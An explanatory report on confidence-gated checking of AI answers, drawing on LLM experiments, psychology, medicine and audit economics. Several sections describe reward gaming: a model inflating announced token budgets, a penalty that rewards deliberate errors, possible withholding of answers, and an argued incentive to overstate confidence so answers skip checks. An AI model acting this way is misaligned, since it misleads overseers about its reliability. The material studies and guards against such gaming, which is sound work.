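| Same model and tools, with revision but no special procedure | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| Challenger only | 50.0 | 52.6 |
| Resolver only | 51.5 | 54.3 |
| Both in one context | 52.6 | 55.3 |
| Both in separate contexts | 53.4 | 56.1 |

Removing the challenger lowered the score by 1.9 points with Gemini and 1.8 with Claude, while removing the resolver lowered it by about 3.5 with each. Running both takes more computation than running one, so some of the gain may come from extra checking in general. Choosing the best attempt cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude, not counting the cost of the ten attempts. Revising the chosen attempt cost about three times as much as choosing it.

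The revision matters because choosing among attempts can't remove an error they all share. On 154 of the banking, consulting and law tasks, all ten of Claude's attempts gave the same answer, and choosing one of them scored only 0.6 points above their average. On 262 tasks where the attempts disagreed, the gain was 6.1 points.

On these tasks, the challenger never refuted a claim that all the attempts got right, but it upheld some errors the attempts shared. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result, while the error was in a later step. A model checking its own work may look in the same places as before, even in a fresh context.

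Zhang and colleagues then let Claude revise its checking instructions after studying failures on a separate set of tasks. The new instructions included a warning not to treat a recalculation as confirmation just because it matches the earlier attempts. Together with the other changes, the warning raised scores on unseen tasks by 6.8 points on the banking, consulting and law benchmark and by 3.7 points on a spreadsheet benchmark.

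## What do studies of people show?

Psychologists have studied for decades how people choose which of their answers to check. In 1990 Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens described two linked processes. *Monitoring* is judging how well one's own thinking is going. *Control* is using that judgement to decide whether to continue, try something else, ask for help or stop. For example, someone who feels unsure of a sum works it out again. Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, compare the two processes to a thermostat, which measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off.

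A person who works this way is using a confidence gate, which is reliable only if they can judge how likely they are to be right. Ackerman and Thompson argue that people can't observe this likelihood, so they infer it from cues. One of the most common cues is how easily an answer came to mind, and an answer that comes easily feels right even when it is wrong.

### Judging one's chances before and after

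In *But I Was So Sure!*, Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016) gave 97 volunteers a series of long anagrams, with 20 seconds to work on each. A word then flashed for about a third of a second, and the volunteers said whether it was the solution. The wrong words resembled the solutions, as "senator" resembles "toaster". One group rated its confidence after answering, another after seeing the word but before answering, and a third before seeing the word.

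The analysis covered 86 people who had done clearly better than guessing. Each step up the four-point confidence scale multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.9 when people gave the rating after answering. The figure was 1.5 for those who had seen the word but not yet answered, and 1.3 for those who hadn't seen it. Answering therefore seems to make people's confidence ratings more accurate, even when it adds no information about the problem. The evidence is thin, though, because the difference between 1.9 and 1.5 only just passed a one-sided significance test.

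*Metacognition about the past and future* (Fleming, Massoni et al., 2016) found a starker difference. In the experiment, 39 people judged which of two circles contained more dots, 200 times each. They rated their confidence after every answer, and before every fifth trial they also predicted whether they would get it right. The AUROC of the predictions was indistinguishable from 0.5, while the ratings given afterward had a higher AUROC. But people made the predictions before the dots appeared, and every trial was equally hard, so they had almost no information to base them on. A model that has read the question has more information.

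With so little to go on, people relied on how confident they had recently felt. The model that best fitted their predictions was

new prediction = old prediction + α × (latest confidence − old prediction),

with α averaging 0.23. Someone who had predicted a 70% chance of success and then felt 90% sure of an answer would predict about 75% next time. A rival model that used actual successes fitted less well. Nobody told the participants whether they were right, so a run of confident errors would have raised their predictions as much as a run of confident successes.

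*Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments* (Otomo and Kawachi, 2026) examined separately whether confident people do better than others and whether a given person does better when more confident, since an average can blur the two. In the study, 26 people each searched 600 times for a target among six striped patches. The table shows how much the odds of a right answer rose when a person's confidence was one standard deviation higher than usual.

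| What the rating covered | Rating before the task | Rating after the task |
|---|---|---|
| One trial | 8% (not significant) | 82% |
| Five trials | 4% (not significant) | 28% |

People with higher average confidence did better, even when they rated their confidence before the task. These early ratings could therefore help decide whose work needs more checking, but they were little help in identifying which answers to check.

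In the two dot and patch experiments, Fleming and colleagues' participants were overconfident both before and after each trial, while Otomo and Kawachi's were underconfident throughout. *The Role of Answer Justification in Multiple-Choice Testing* (2025) reports that students overestimated their exam scores beforehand and were more accurate, or even underconfident, afterward.

### How confidence controls checking

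Valerie Thompson and colleagues tested whether people act on these judgements by asking for two answers to the same problem. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, rated how right it felt, and then took as long as they liked to reconsider. According to Ackerman and Thompson, people whose first answer felt right spent little time reconsidering it and seldom changed it. When the *feeling of rightness* was weaker, people thought longer and changed their answers more often. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013) found that faster answers felt more right, and that this feeling predicted how much people reconsidered.

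In a well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. When asked what the ball costs, most people say 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Adding up the prices takes a few seconds and exposes the mistake, but someone who feels sure of 10 cents is unlikely to check.

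Misleading problems like this one also make people less likely to say that they don't know. Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, compares them with word puzzles, such as finding the word that goes with "pine", "crab" and "sauce" (it is "apple"). When participants could answer "I don't know", they did so on about 25% of the word puzzles and got about 55% of their other answers right. On the misleading problems, they got about 35% right but said "I don't know" only 7% of the time. A gate based on their doubts would have checked fewer answers on the misleading problems, where they made more errors.

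Lower confidence also leads people to look for more information. In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* (2019), people judged colours and could choose to see them again. They did so more often in conditions where they were less confident, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy, speed and difficulty. *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* (2024) describes the same pattern in several earlier studies, but notes there was little direct evidence on what happens when confidence is too high.

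In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, Hong, Son and Kim (2026) asked 86 students to diagnose invented patients by choosing among four illnesses. They randomly assigned students to get no medical information, to study a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, or to keep the sheet throughout. In the second of two experiments, the students could ask for more symptoms after their first diagnosis and again after their second.

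| Group | Confidence minus accuracy, first diagnosis | Asked for more after first diagnosis | Asked for more after second diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sheet | 16 points | 60% | 45% |
| Sheet for five minutes | 28 points | 42% | 33% |
| Sheet throughout | 12 points | 60% | 61% |

Five minutes of reading made students more overconfident and less inclined to look further, but it didn't make their diagnoses measurably worse in this experiment. In the first experiment, where everyone saw all the symptoms, the later symptoms hadn't significantly improved accuracy, so the students who stopped early in this one skipped a check that was unlikely to help them. If the check had been more informative, the same overconfidence could have made their diagnoses much less accurate.

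### A standard that loosens with time

People also lower their standards as they work. In Ackerman (2013), *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, 44 students solved word puzzles and rated their confidence every 15 seconds. Confidence usually rose during a puzzle, but the answers that took longest had the lowest final confidence. In one group, students kept working on the second-fastest quarter of puzzles after first ratings that averaged 33%, but on the slowest quarter they handed in answers with that same average confidence.

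Ackerman's explanation is that the longer people spend on a question, the less confident they need to be before answering. People may also feel less certain of an answer just because it took them a long time. But students who could say "don't know" still gave answers they doubted after long thought, which suggests they had come to find those answers acceptable.

In three later experiments with 596 participants, Ackerman found that the level of confidence at which people give up stays about the same however long they have been thinking. Their standard for answering therefore falls toward a fixed standard for giving up. In *Conformal Thinking*, the method with two thresholds described earlier, the standard for answering is fixed and the standard for continuing rises. Both people and the system eventually stop working on a hard problem, but people tend to finish with a doubtful answer where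 the system would give up.

### Contrary evidence after a confident choice

People who look again may not make good use of what they see. Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) tested this with clouds of moving dots in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*. Participants judged whether the dots were drifting left or right, rated their confidence, then saw a second cloud and decided again. The second cloud always drifted in the same direction as the first, so it could only help them answer correctly.

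In the first study, of 28 people, some clouds had more dots moving in both directions. These extra dots raised confidence by an average of 2.4 percentage points without changing accuracy. People whose confidence rose more also tended to have a larger drop in how often they changed their minds, with a correlation of −0.69.

The second study, with 23 people, used the speed and accuracy of the second decisions to separate two explanations. Confident people might start closer to their first answer, which is reasonable if they had seen strong evidence for it. Or they might take in new evidence more slowly when it contradicts them, which is a bias. Rollwage and colleagues found both, but the bias was larger. In the third study, they recorded the brain activity of 25 people. After a confident choice, the activity closely followed new evidence that agreed with the choice, but largely failed to follow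 evidence that contradicted it.

These were small groups doing a very simple task, and Rollwage and colleagues point out that ignoring contrary evidence can be useful when it is misleading. If the bias extends to harder decisions, making people check their confident answers will help less than the quality of the evidence suggests, because they would look at the evidence against their answer but give it too little weight.

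### Physicians on hard cases

*Bold and Wrong* describes a 2013 study by Meyer, Singh and colleagues (not the Meyer whose trivia tests appear in earlier sections). The researchers gave 118 US general internists two easier and two harder written cases. The physicians received each patient's history, examination findings and test results in stages, and gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating at each stage.

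Physicians were almost ten times as accurate on the easier cases as on the harder ones, but their confidence hardly differed. More confident physicians asked for fewer additional tests. On harder cases, physicians asked for reference material more often, but mostly didn't ask for more tests or second opinions.

Two other studies show similar patterns. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (2025) reports accuracy and confidence for each of seven cases, and *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* compares 60 correctly solved cases with 51 incorrectly solved ones.

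| Who made the diagnosis | Cases compared | Share right | Confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General internists | Easier and harder | 55.3% and 5.8% | 7.2 and 6.4 |
| Dentists and dental students | Most and least often solved | 69.8% and 34.9% | 7.2 and 6.3 |
| Physicians, hormone disorders | Solved and unsolved | n/a | 8 and 8 (medians) |

The dental participants were least confident about a case that 54% of them got right, even though only 35% got another case right. A rule that sent the case with the lowest confidence for a second opinion would have missed the case that more of them got wrong.

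Requests for help can be just as poorly targeted. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, medical residents wanted to consult another resource in 63% of cases. They wanted help with 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Choosing 63% of the cases at random would have covered 63% of the errors on average, only slightly fewer than the residents' 68%.

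Confidence in a medical diagnosis is sometimes more informative than this. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (2025), a study of facial melanoma, accuracy generally rose with confidence. Still, 20% to 24% of highly confident diagnoses were wrong, depending on the participants' level of experience.

### Confident errors can be easy to correct

Once people learn the right answer, they are more likely to correct errors they were sure of than errors they doubted. Psychologists call this the *hypercorrection effect* and often explain it by saying that people pay more attention to feedback that surprises them.

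*Memory and truth* measures the effect with a statistic called gamma, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that people adopted the feedback more often when they had been more confident in their error. With true feedback, gamma averaged 0.26 across 24 people.

This seems to conflict with the moving-dot experiments, in which confident people resisted correction. The difference may be that the dots were ambiguous, so a participant could fail to take them in, while feedback that states the answer leaves little to interpret. People might therefore keep a confident error after a second look at ambiguous evidence, but correct it after seeing an encyclopedia entry or a program's output. A model that checks only when its confidence is low would never get such feedback on its confident errors, the kind people correct most readily when told the answer.

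Hypercorrection also occurs when the feedback is false. When the researchers responded to an error with a different false answer, people were more likely to accept it if they had been confident in the error (gamma = 0.41). When the original answer was right, confidence had no clear relation to whether people adopted false feedback, though only 16 people provided data. A committed check that covers every confident answer could do harm if the checker is often wrong and people trust it.

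People can also trust a language model's advice too much. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip, with optional advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had removed one key step from each piece of advice. People with less confidence in themselves, or more in the AI, were more likely to ask for advice. Those who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but often didn't notice the missing step.

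In a second study, Colombatto and colleagues gave the advice to a random selection of 300 people. The advice raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves. In the first study, doubt had led people to consult the AI. But the AI's advice also needed checking, and reading it seems to make people feel less need to check.

### Checks fixed in advance

Medicine has several checks that are set in advance and happen whether or not anyone feels unsure. In double reading, two radiologists examine every scan. In an independent double check, a second nurse works out a drug dose without seeing the first nurse's result. With a surgical checklist, the team confirms the same items before every operation. Double reading and double checks bring in another person, while a checklist mostly has the same people look again.

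Guided reflection is another committed check that relies on the same person. After making a diagnosis, the physician or student has to list alternatives and reconsider. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, participants kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. When they changed it, they were as likely to replace a right diagnosis with a wrong one as the reverse, so the errors corrected and the errors introduced cancelled out in the earlier formula for a check's gain.

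Students who had to list more alternatives were no more likely to correct a wrong first diagnosis either. They could come up with the right alternative but seldom switched to it, so their difficulty was in choosing between diagnoses rather than thinking of them. Verifier-guided search has the same problem when one candidate is right but the verifier scores a wrong one higher.

Reflection seems to work better for people who know more. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes an experiment in which deliberate reflection made residents more accurate on complex cases but made medical students less accurate. The residents may have improved just because they had more time. In another study it describes, hospital physicians used a guided tool to review cases in which patients had been readmitted. They changed how they planned discharges, and readmissions within 30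 days fell and stayed lower. Unlike the students, these physicians knew how their cases had turned out, so they had feedback as well as time to think.

These results concern people rechecking their own work, which has limited value no matter how a system decides when to do it. They are not evidence against committing in advance to checks by a second person or an outside source.

### Which findings carry over to language models

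Researchers have tested some of these effects in language models. Others are only analogies, which suggest what to look for in a model but don't show that models have the same effect.

| Finding in people | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|
| Confidence is more accurate after the task than before | Tested by Kale and by Finlay and colleagues; usually true, but often by a small margin |
| People keep answers they feel sure of | Tested by Kumaran and colleagues; Gemma was more likely to endorse its errors when it had been confident |
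| Confident people discount contrary evidence | Tested in part; Gemma changed its answer less often when it could see it, but gave contrary advice too much weight when it couldn't |
| Doubt leads people to seek information | Mostly an analogy; in a confidence gate, the designer makes doubt trigger the check |
| The standard for answering loosens with time | Analogy |
| Confident errors are easier to correct after feedback | Analogy |

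Even when people and models show similar results, the causes may differ. People have limited time, and spending longer on one puzzle delays the next, so they have a reason to accept a doubtful answer. A model has that reason only if its training or instructions provide it.

People and models also differ in memory, which affects how to design a check. A physician can't forget a diagnosis before reconsidering it, so a check that is blind to the first answer needs a second physician. A blind check is much easier to arrange with a model, because it only takes a new call that leaves out the first answer. But the new call has the same learned errors as the first, whereas a second physician may have learned different things.

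## How does training change confidence and checking?

In a confidence gate, a rule outside the model triggers the check, so the model doesn't have to act on its own low confidence. But reasoning models also recheck steps without being told to, and training affects both this rechecking and the confidence figures a gate uses. Better confidence figures would change a model's own behaviour only if the model acts on its confidence.

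### Do models act on their confidence?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this by letting models decline to answer. They turned 1,000 obscure factual questions from SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions with four options, and ran an experiment in four phases:

1. The model answered every question. This gave two measures of confidence: the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to improve calibration, and a figure the model stated when shown its answer.
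2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain.
3. The researchers changed the model's internal state to raise or lower its confidence, and counted how often it abstained.
4. They told the model to abstain when its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it would abstain on much better than their difficulty or topic did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. In all four models tested, adding stated confidence further improved the prediction of abstention, although stated confidence was worse than the option probabilities at predicting which answers were right.

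GPT-4o's abstentions weren't very selective, however. It gave 637 right and 363 wrong answers in the first phase, and 300 right and 134 wrong in the second, so it gave up 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones. The prompt may partly explain this, since it included an instruction to be cautious and a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.

The researchers used Gemma 3 27B for the third phase because they needed access to the model's internals. They took 25 correct answers with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and calculated the average difference in the network's state between the two groups. The abstention rate was 28.2% without intervention, fell to 7.0% when they pushed the state toward high confidence, and rose to 66.5% when they pushed it toward low confidence.

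This is strong evidence that something in the network's state controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it is confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the 50 examples by the gap between the model's confidence in its best option and its probability of abstaining, so the push may have acted partly on the choice to abstain. They attribute 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence, but their measure of those shifts also includes the probability of abstaining.

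In the fourth phase, the models abstained more when given higher thresholds, but they didn't apply the thresholds accurately. According to the rule that best fitted its choices, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 80% and the instructed threshold was only 46%. Gemma barely responded to the original instruction, so the researchers had to find a wording that worked. A designer who writes "check your answer if you are less than 80% sure" in a prompt therefore can't count on the model to use that threshold. The models answered without reasoning, so the results may not apply to rechecking during long reasoning.

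### Rewarding only correct answers

Models learn to reason largely through *reinforcement learning*, in which they attempt many problems and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of how confident the model says it is, so a reckless guess is penalized no more than an admission of doubt.

Finlay and colleagues included this kind of training in their comparison on mathematics problems, alongside RLCR, which adds a reward for calibration.

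| Training | Accuracy, 7B | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 76.1% | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.609 |
| Correctness only | 78.9% | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.528 |
| Correctness and calibration (RLCR) | 78.6% | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.807 |

After training on correctness alone, the smaller model got 21.1% of the problems wrong and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.211. These figures match because the model reported nearly 100% confidence on almost every answer. Checking only answers with confidence below 0.9 would therefore have meant checking almost none. The larger model was also overconfident on SimpleQA, where it got only 5% of the questions right but its figures imply an average confidence of about 0.99.

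A model's other signals can still help predict whether its answer is right after its stated confidence no longer does. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the paper that introduced RLCR, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. After training that rewarded only correctness, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, while the probabilities of its answer tokens scored 0.72. On mathematics, the token probabilities were almost useless (0.52), but a separate classifier trained on the model's solutions reached 0.78. A designer can therefore still build a gate for such a model, but has to test which signal works on the task.

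### Making confident errors expensive

RLCR's reward for an answer with stated confidence q is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Squaring the error makes the penalty grow faster as confidence in a wrong answer rises. Raising confidence from 0.9 to 1 cuts the penalty by only 0.01 if the answer is right and adds 0.19 if it is wrong, so it lowers the average penalty only when such answers are right more than 95% of the time.

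If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being right.

Not every penalty for miscalibration has both properties. Damani and colleagues show that a logarithmic penalty, which is common in forecasting, can reward deliberate errors. With that penalty, a right answer would score 1 + ln q and a wrong one ln(1 − q), where q is the model's stated confidence. An honest attempt with a 50% chance of success would score −0.19 on average, while an answer the model knows is wrong, given with zero confidence, would score 0. The deliberate error scores higher whenever the honest attempt has less than about a 65% chance of success. Under RLCR, an honest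 attempt with probability p of success scores p² on average, which is never below zero.

On the questions used for training, RLCR was almost as accurate as correctness-only training, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 rather than 0.37. On six other sets of questions, ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after correctness-only training and 0.21 after RLCR, which is still large. On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model sometimes gave contradictory answers confidences that added up to more than 1.

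The training reward affected calibration much more than instructions did. Telling the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model, which was also rewarded for calibration, had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis.

Still, no reward can train a model to be less confident in an error than in a right answer if it can't tell the two apart, so some errors can pass a gate based on confidence even when the model is perfectly calibrated.

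### Training a model to announce a budget

Training can also teach a model to commit to its own token budget before answering. In *SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model reads the question, states how many tokens it will use, and then writes a solution of about that length. The budget covers the whole solution, including any checking.

The model first learns the format from examples and is then trained with reinforcement learning, where a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one. The model loses points if it announces a budget larger than the original model needed to answer the question correctly. It also loses points if the solution's length differs from the budget by more than a fraction α of the budget.

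The table gives accuracy and average length for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In the middle column, the model's output included a budget, but training rewarded only format and correctness.

| Problems | Original model | Format and correctness only | SelfBudgeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.1%, 2,865 tokens | 84.6%, 1,258 tokens | 84.1%, 1,232 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 74.9%, 5,327 tokens | 76.3%, 3,123 tokens | 78.5%, 2,327 tokens |
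| AIME 2025 | 22.2%, 14,444 tokens | 20.0%, 11,095 tokens | 21.1%, 4,288 tokens |

The budget rewards added almost nothing to ordinary training on the school problems in GSM8K. They made the most difference on the competition problems in AIME 2025, where they cut the length by more than half.

Li and colleagues also found that the model learned during training to inflate its budgets, which increased its reward. Among correct answers within the tolerance, the reward was highest for the shortest solutions relative to the budget. Suppose α is 0.5 and a correct solution takes 500 tokens. By the paper's formula, announcing a budget of 500 tokens earns 0.75, while announcing 1,000 earns the full 1.0, provided that the original model needed at least 1,000. The researchers countered the inflation by gradually reducing the tolerance from 6.0 to 0.1.

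### Learning to check when unsure

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also learn to vary its checking as it works, even without being trained to check. They presented their paper, *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference.

Researchers had small Llama and Qwen models answer each GSM8K training question ten times. They used the share of correct answers as a confidence label and trained each model to state that figure after its answer. The training applied only to the confidence figure and did not constrain how the model reasoned.

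After this training, 20% of the Llama model's responses contained self-checking, such as recalculating a result, up from less than 1.5%. Responses with lower stated confidence contained self-checking more often. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 68.7% to 71.3%, and the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.51 to 0.81. When the researchers replaced the labels with random ones, about four-fifths of the increase in response length disappeared, so most of that increase depended on the model learning something true about its chances of being right.

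The stated confidence can't have triggered the checking, because the model wrote it last. A sense of difficulty earlier in the response may have caused both. Or the model may have reported low confidence because its checks had found problems.

Training worked worse when the model gave its confidence figure before reasoning. Accuracy fell below the untrained model's, and it fell sharply unless training included a penalty for changing how the model reasoned. CALIBER also puts the figure before the reasoning, but it rewards correct answers too, which may explain why its accuracy held up.

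A model that learns to check more when it is unsure has learned something like a confidence gate. Like such a gate, it can miss errors it is confident about, because it tends to write shorter responses and check less in those cases.

### Which rechecks are worth making?

Larger reasoning models have the opposite problem of checking too much. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 classify the steps in four models' solutions to mathematics problems. The models often spent about a third of their steps reflecting on their own work. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of those reflections were rechecks of an earlier result, and the rest were mostly changes of approach. Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks found no error.

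Some of the earlier results may still have been wrong, because the classification counts a recheck as confirming whenever it finds no error, even if it missed one. And if one recheck in ten corrects a mistake, rechecking may still be worthwhile under the rule derived earlier, depending on how much computation it takes.

Long and colleagues measured the effect of stopping the rechecks. Their system detects the start of a recheck and inserts a sentence to tell the model that the result needs no further checking. A selective version first looks up the 30 most similar rechecks in a collection of about 10,000 from earlier problems, and intervenes only if more than 80% of those 30 found nothing. Neither version trains the model.

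| Model | Accuracy, stopping all rechecks | Accuracy, stopping selectively | Length, all | Length, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.4 points | +0.5 points | −11% | −9% |
| DeepSeek-7B | −2.5 points | −0.9 points | −11% | −8% |
| QwQ-32B | −1.7 points | +0.6 points | −13% | −9% |

The selective version kept most of the savings with little loss on average. Results on individual benchmarks varied more, from a gain of 4.2 points to a loss of 2.9. Both extremes were for QwQ-32B on small sets of competition problems.

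The selective rule decides whether to stop a check based on the record of similar checks instead of the model's confidence. It can let a check go ahead on a step the model is sure of if such steps have often been wrong before. But it can only stop checks the model has already started, so it never adds a check when the model makes a confident error and doesn't start one itself.

### Reasoning that follows the answer

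Even long reasoning contains little real checking if the model settles on its answer at the start. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by cutting off the reasoning at 11 points and asking for an answer each time. If the provisional answers match the final one from the beginning, the model has *premature confidence*. Confidence here means agreement among answers, not a confidence level the model states.

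Another model then searched the reasoning for logical flaws. On commonsense questions, reasoning with premature confidence averaged 0.47 flaws, compared with 0.17 when agreement grew gradually. The differences were smaller on graduate-level science questions (2.78 and 2.50) and multi-step puzzles (1.14 and 1.05). On the commonsense questions, premature confidence was linked to more flaws even among right answers, so the worse reasoning behind wrong answers doesn't fully explain the link.

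Gai and colleagues argue that rewarding only the final answer makes premature confidence worse. They trained a small model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. At some points in training, the model had stopped writing out its reasoning. When told to write it anyway, one such version got 59 of 100 puzzles right and produced 169 flaws. A version that had kept reasoning in the usual way got 98 right and produced two flaws.

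To discourage this, the researchers took provisional answers at six evenly spaced points and measured the share that were *right* at each one, from c₁ to c₆. During training, they subtracted a multiple of

0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.1c₄ − 0.3c₅ − 0.5c₆

from the signal that determines how strongly to reinforce each attempt. If the provisional answers are right from the start, the sum is zero. If the share rises steadily from 0 to 1, the sum is −0.7, which earns the attempt a bonus.

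On hard Countdown puzzles, accuracy rose from 19.1% with ordinary training to 61.1% with the adjustment, and the share of flawed solutions fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. Some of the gain came from rewarding partial progress in failed attempts. When the adjustment applied only to successful attempts, accuracy rose by 24 points instead of 42. Gains were smaller elsewhere, at 2.9 to 5.8 points on science questions.

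A model might also learn to game this reward by holding back an answer it already has. An attempt whose provisional answers switch from all wrong to all right halfway through has a sum of −0.9, so it earns a larger bonus than one that improves steadily. Gai and colleagues don't report models holding back answers in this way.

### When high confidence exempts an answer from checking

A confidence gate could give a model a reason to overstate its confidence. Suppose training gives a model one point whenever its answer gets through, whether or not the answer is right. Answers with confidence below 0.8 go to a checker with catch rate r, and the model gets nothing if the checker finds an error. If an answer has a chance p of being right, reporting a confidence of at least 0.8 raises the expected reward by

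(1 − p) × r.

The gain from overstating is therefore largest for the answers most likely to be wrong.

Adding a calibration reward reduces the incentive to overstate confidence but doesn't remove it. With the Brier score, raising stated confidence from p to the threshold of 0.8 lowers the calibration reward by (0.8 − p)² on average. If p is 0.5 and r is 80%, overstating gains 0.4 and loses 0.09, so the calibration reward would need about 4.4 times the weight to prevent it. If p is 0.75, overstating gains 0.2 and loses only 0.0025. Overstating will still increase the total reward for some answers just below the threshold, however large the weight. A cluster of confidence figures just above the threshold would be a warning sign.

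The calibration reward also works only if confident answers are graded. In mathematics training, a program usually grades all of them. If a company instead trains a model on records from a deployed gate, which lets confident answers through unchecked, the model isn't penalized for confident errors.

The experiments support parts of this argument. Li and colleagues observed a model inflating a number it announced because the reward favoured it, but the number was a budget rather than a confidence level. Training that rewarded only correctness pushed stated confidence to nearly 100%, but the model gained no reward by overstating it. None of these experiments trained a model with a gate that let confident answers skip checking, so the claim that a model would learn to overstate its confidence to avoid checks is a prediction from the incentives.

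### What economists know about audits

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which one person knows something that another can find out only by paying for a check. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979), the hidden fact is a person's income. A borrower gains by claiming to be too poor to repay a loan. Under the best contract with fixed rules for checking, the lender therefore verifies claims of poverty and accepts full repayment without checking, much as in ordinary debt and bankruptcy.

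A lender checks the claims that would benefit the borrower if they were false. A confidence gate does the opposite when a model is rewarded for getting its answers accepted. Reporting high confidence then benefits the model, but the gate accepts high-confidence answers and checks the ones reported with low confidence.

Checking every confident answer would remove the savings from using a gate. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that random audits work best for this kind of problem. Occasional checks deter false claims if the penalty is large enough.

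Suppose a gate sends every doubted answer to be checked, and a random audit checks a share a of the confident ones. The model loses one point for an error caught in a doubted answer and K points for an error caught in a confident one. It gains nothing by overstating its confidence when a × K is at least 1, so auditing 10% of confident answers requires a penalty of at least ten points. Unlike the calibration reward, this also works for answers just below the threshold, because the chance of being wrong scales the expected penalty equally whether the model reports doubt or confidence.

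With a larger penalty, the model scores best by reporting doubt about every answer. A small deduction for each doubted answer prevents this. Suppose 10% of answers are audited, the penalty is 20 points, the catch rate is 80% and the deduction is 0.16 points. If p is the chance that the answer is right, a confident report loses 1.6 × (1 − p) points on average and a doubtful one loses 0.8 × (1 − p) + 0.16. The model then scores best by reporting doubt exactly when its chance of being wrong is above 20%.

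These calculations assume that the model responds to average rewards, as a taxpayer might weigh the odds of an audit. A model in training learns from the penalties it actually receives, and in this example only 8% of confident errors would bring one. Penalties that are so large and so rare could make training unstable, or have little effect in a short run. (Random audits also have a simpler use in measuring how often confident answers are wrong, which the next section covers.)

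Audits also can't deter errors that the checker misses. If the checker is easily persuaded, training will still reward confident wrong answers that look right to it, no matter how many answers the checker audits.

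## How can one test whether a confidence gate misses confident errors?

A confidence gate sends only doubtful answers for checking, so the records show errors only in those answers. Suppose a system has answered 10,000 questions. It released 7,000 confident answers unchecked, and its checks on the other 3,000 found 400 errors. The records would be the same whether the confident answers contained no errors or 3,000 errors, so nobody can determine the number from the records alone.

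Some errors come to light without a test. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost point out in *Beat the Machine* that a customer will eventually report a fraudulent card payment that a detector missed, whereas a company that filters hateful web pages may never learn that one got through. Many of a language model's errors also stay hidden, because someone who asks for a date they don't know is unlikely to notice a wrong answer.

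### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. A screening test is cheap, but the procedure that shows whether a patient has the disease may be invasive, so doctors mostly use it on patients with an abnormal screening result. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) contains an invented example with 500 patients.

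| Scan | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

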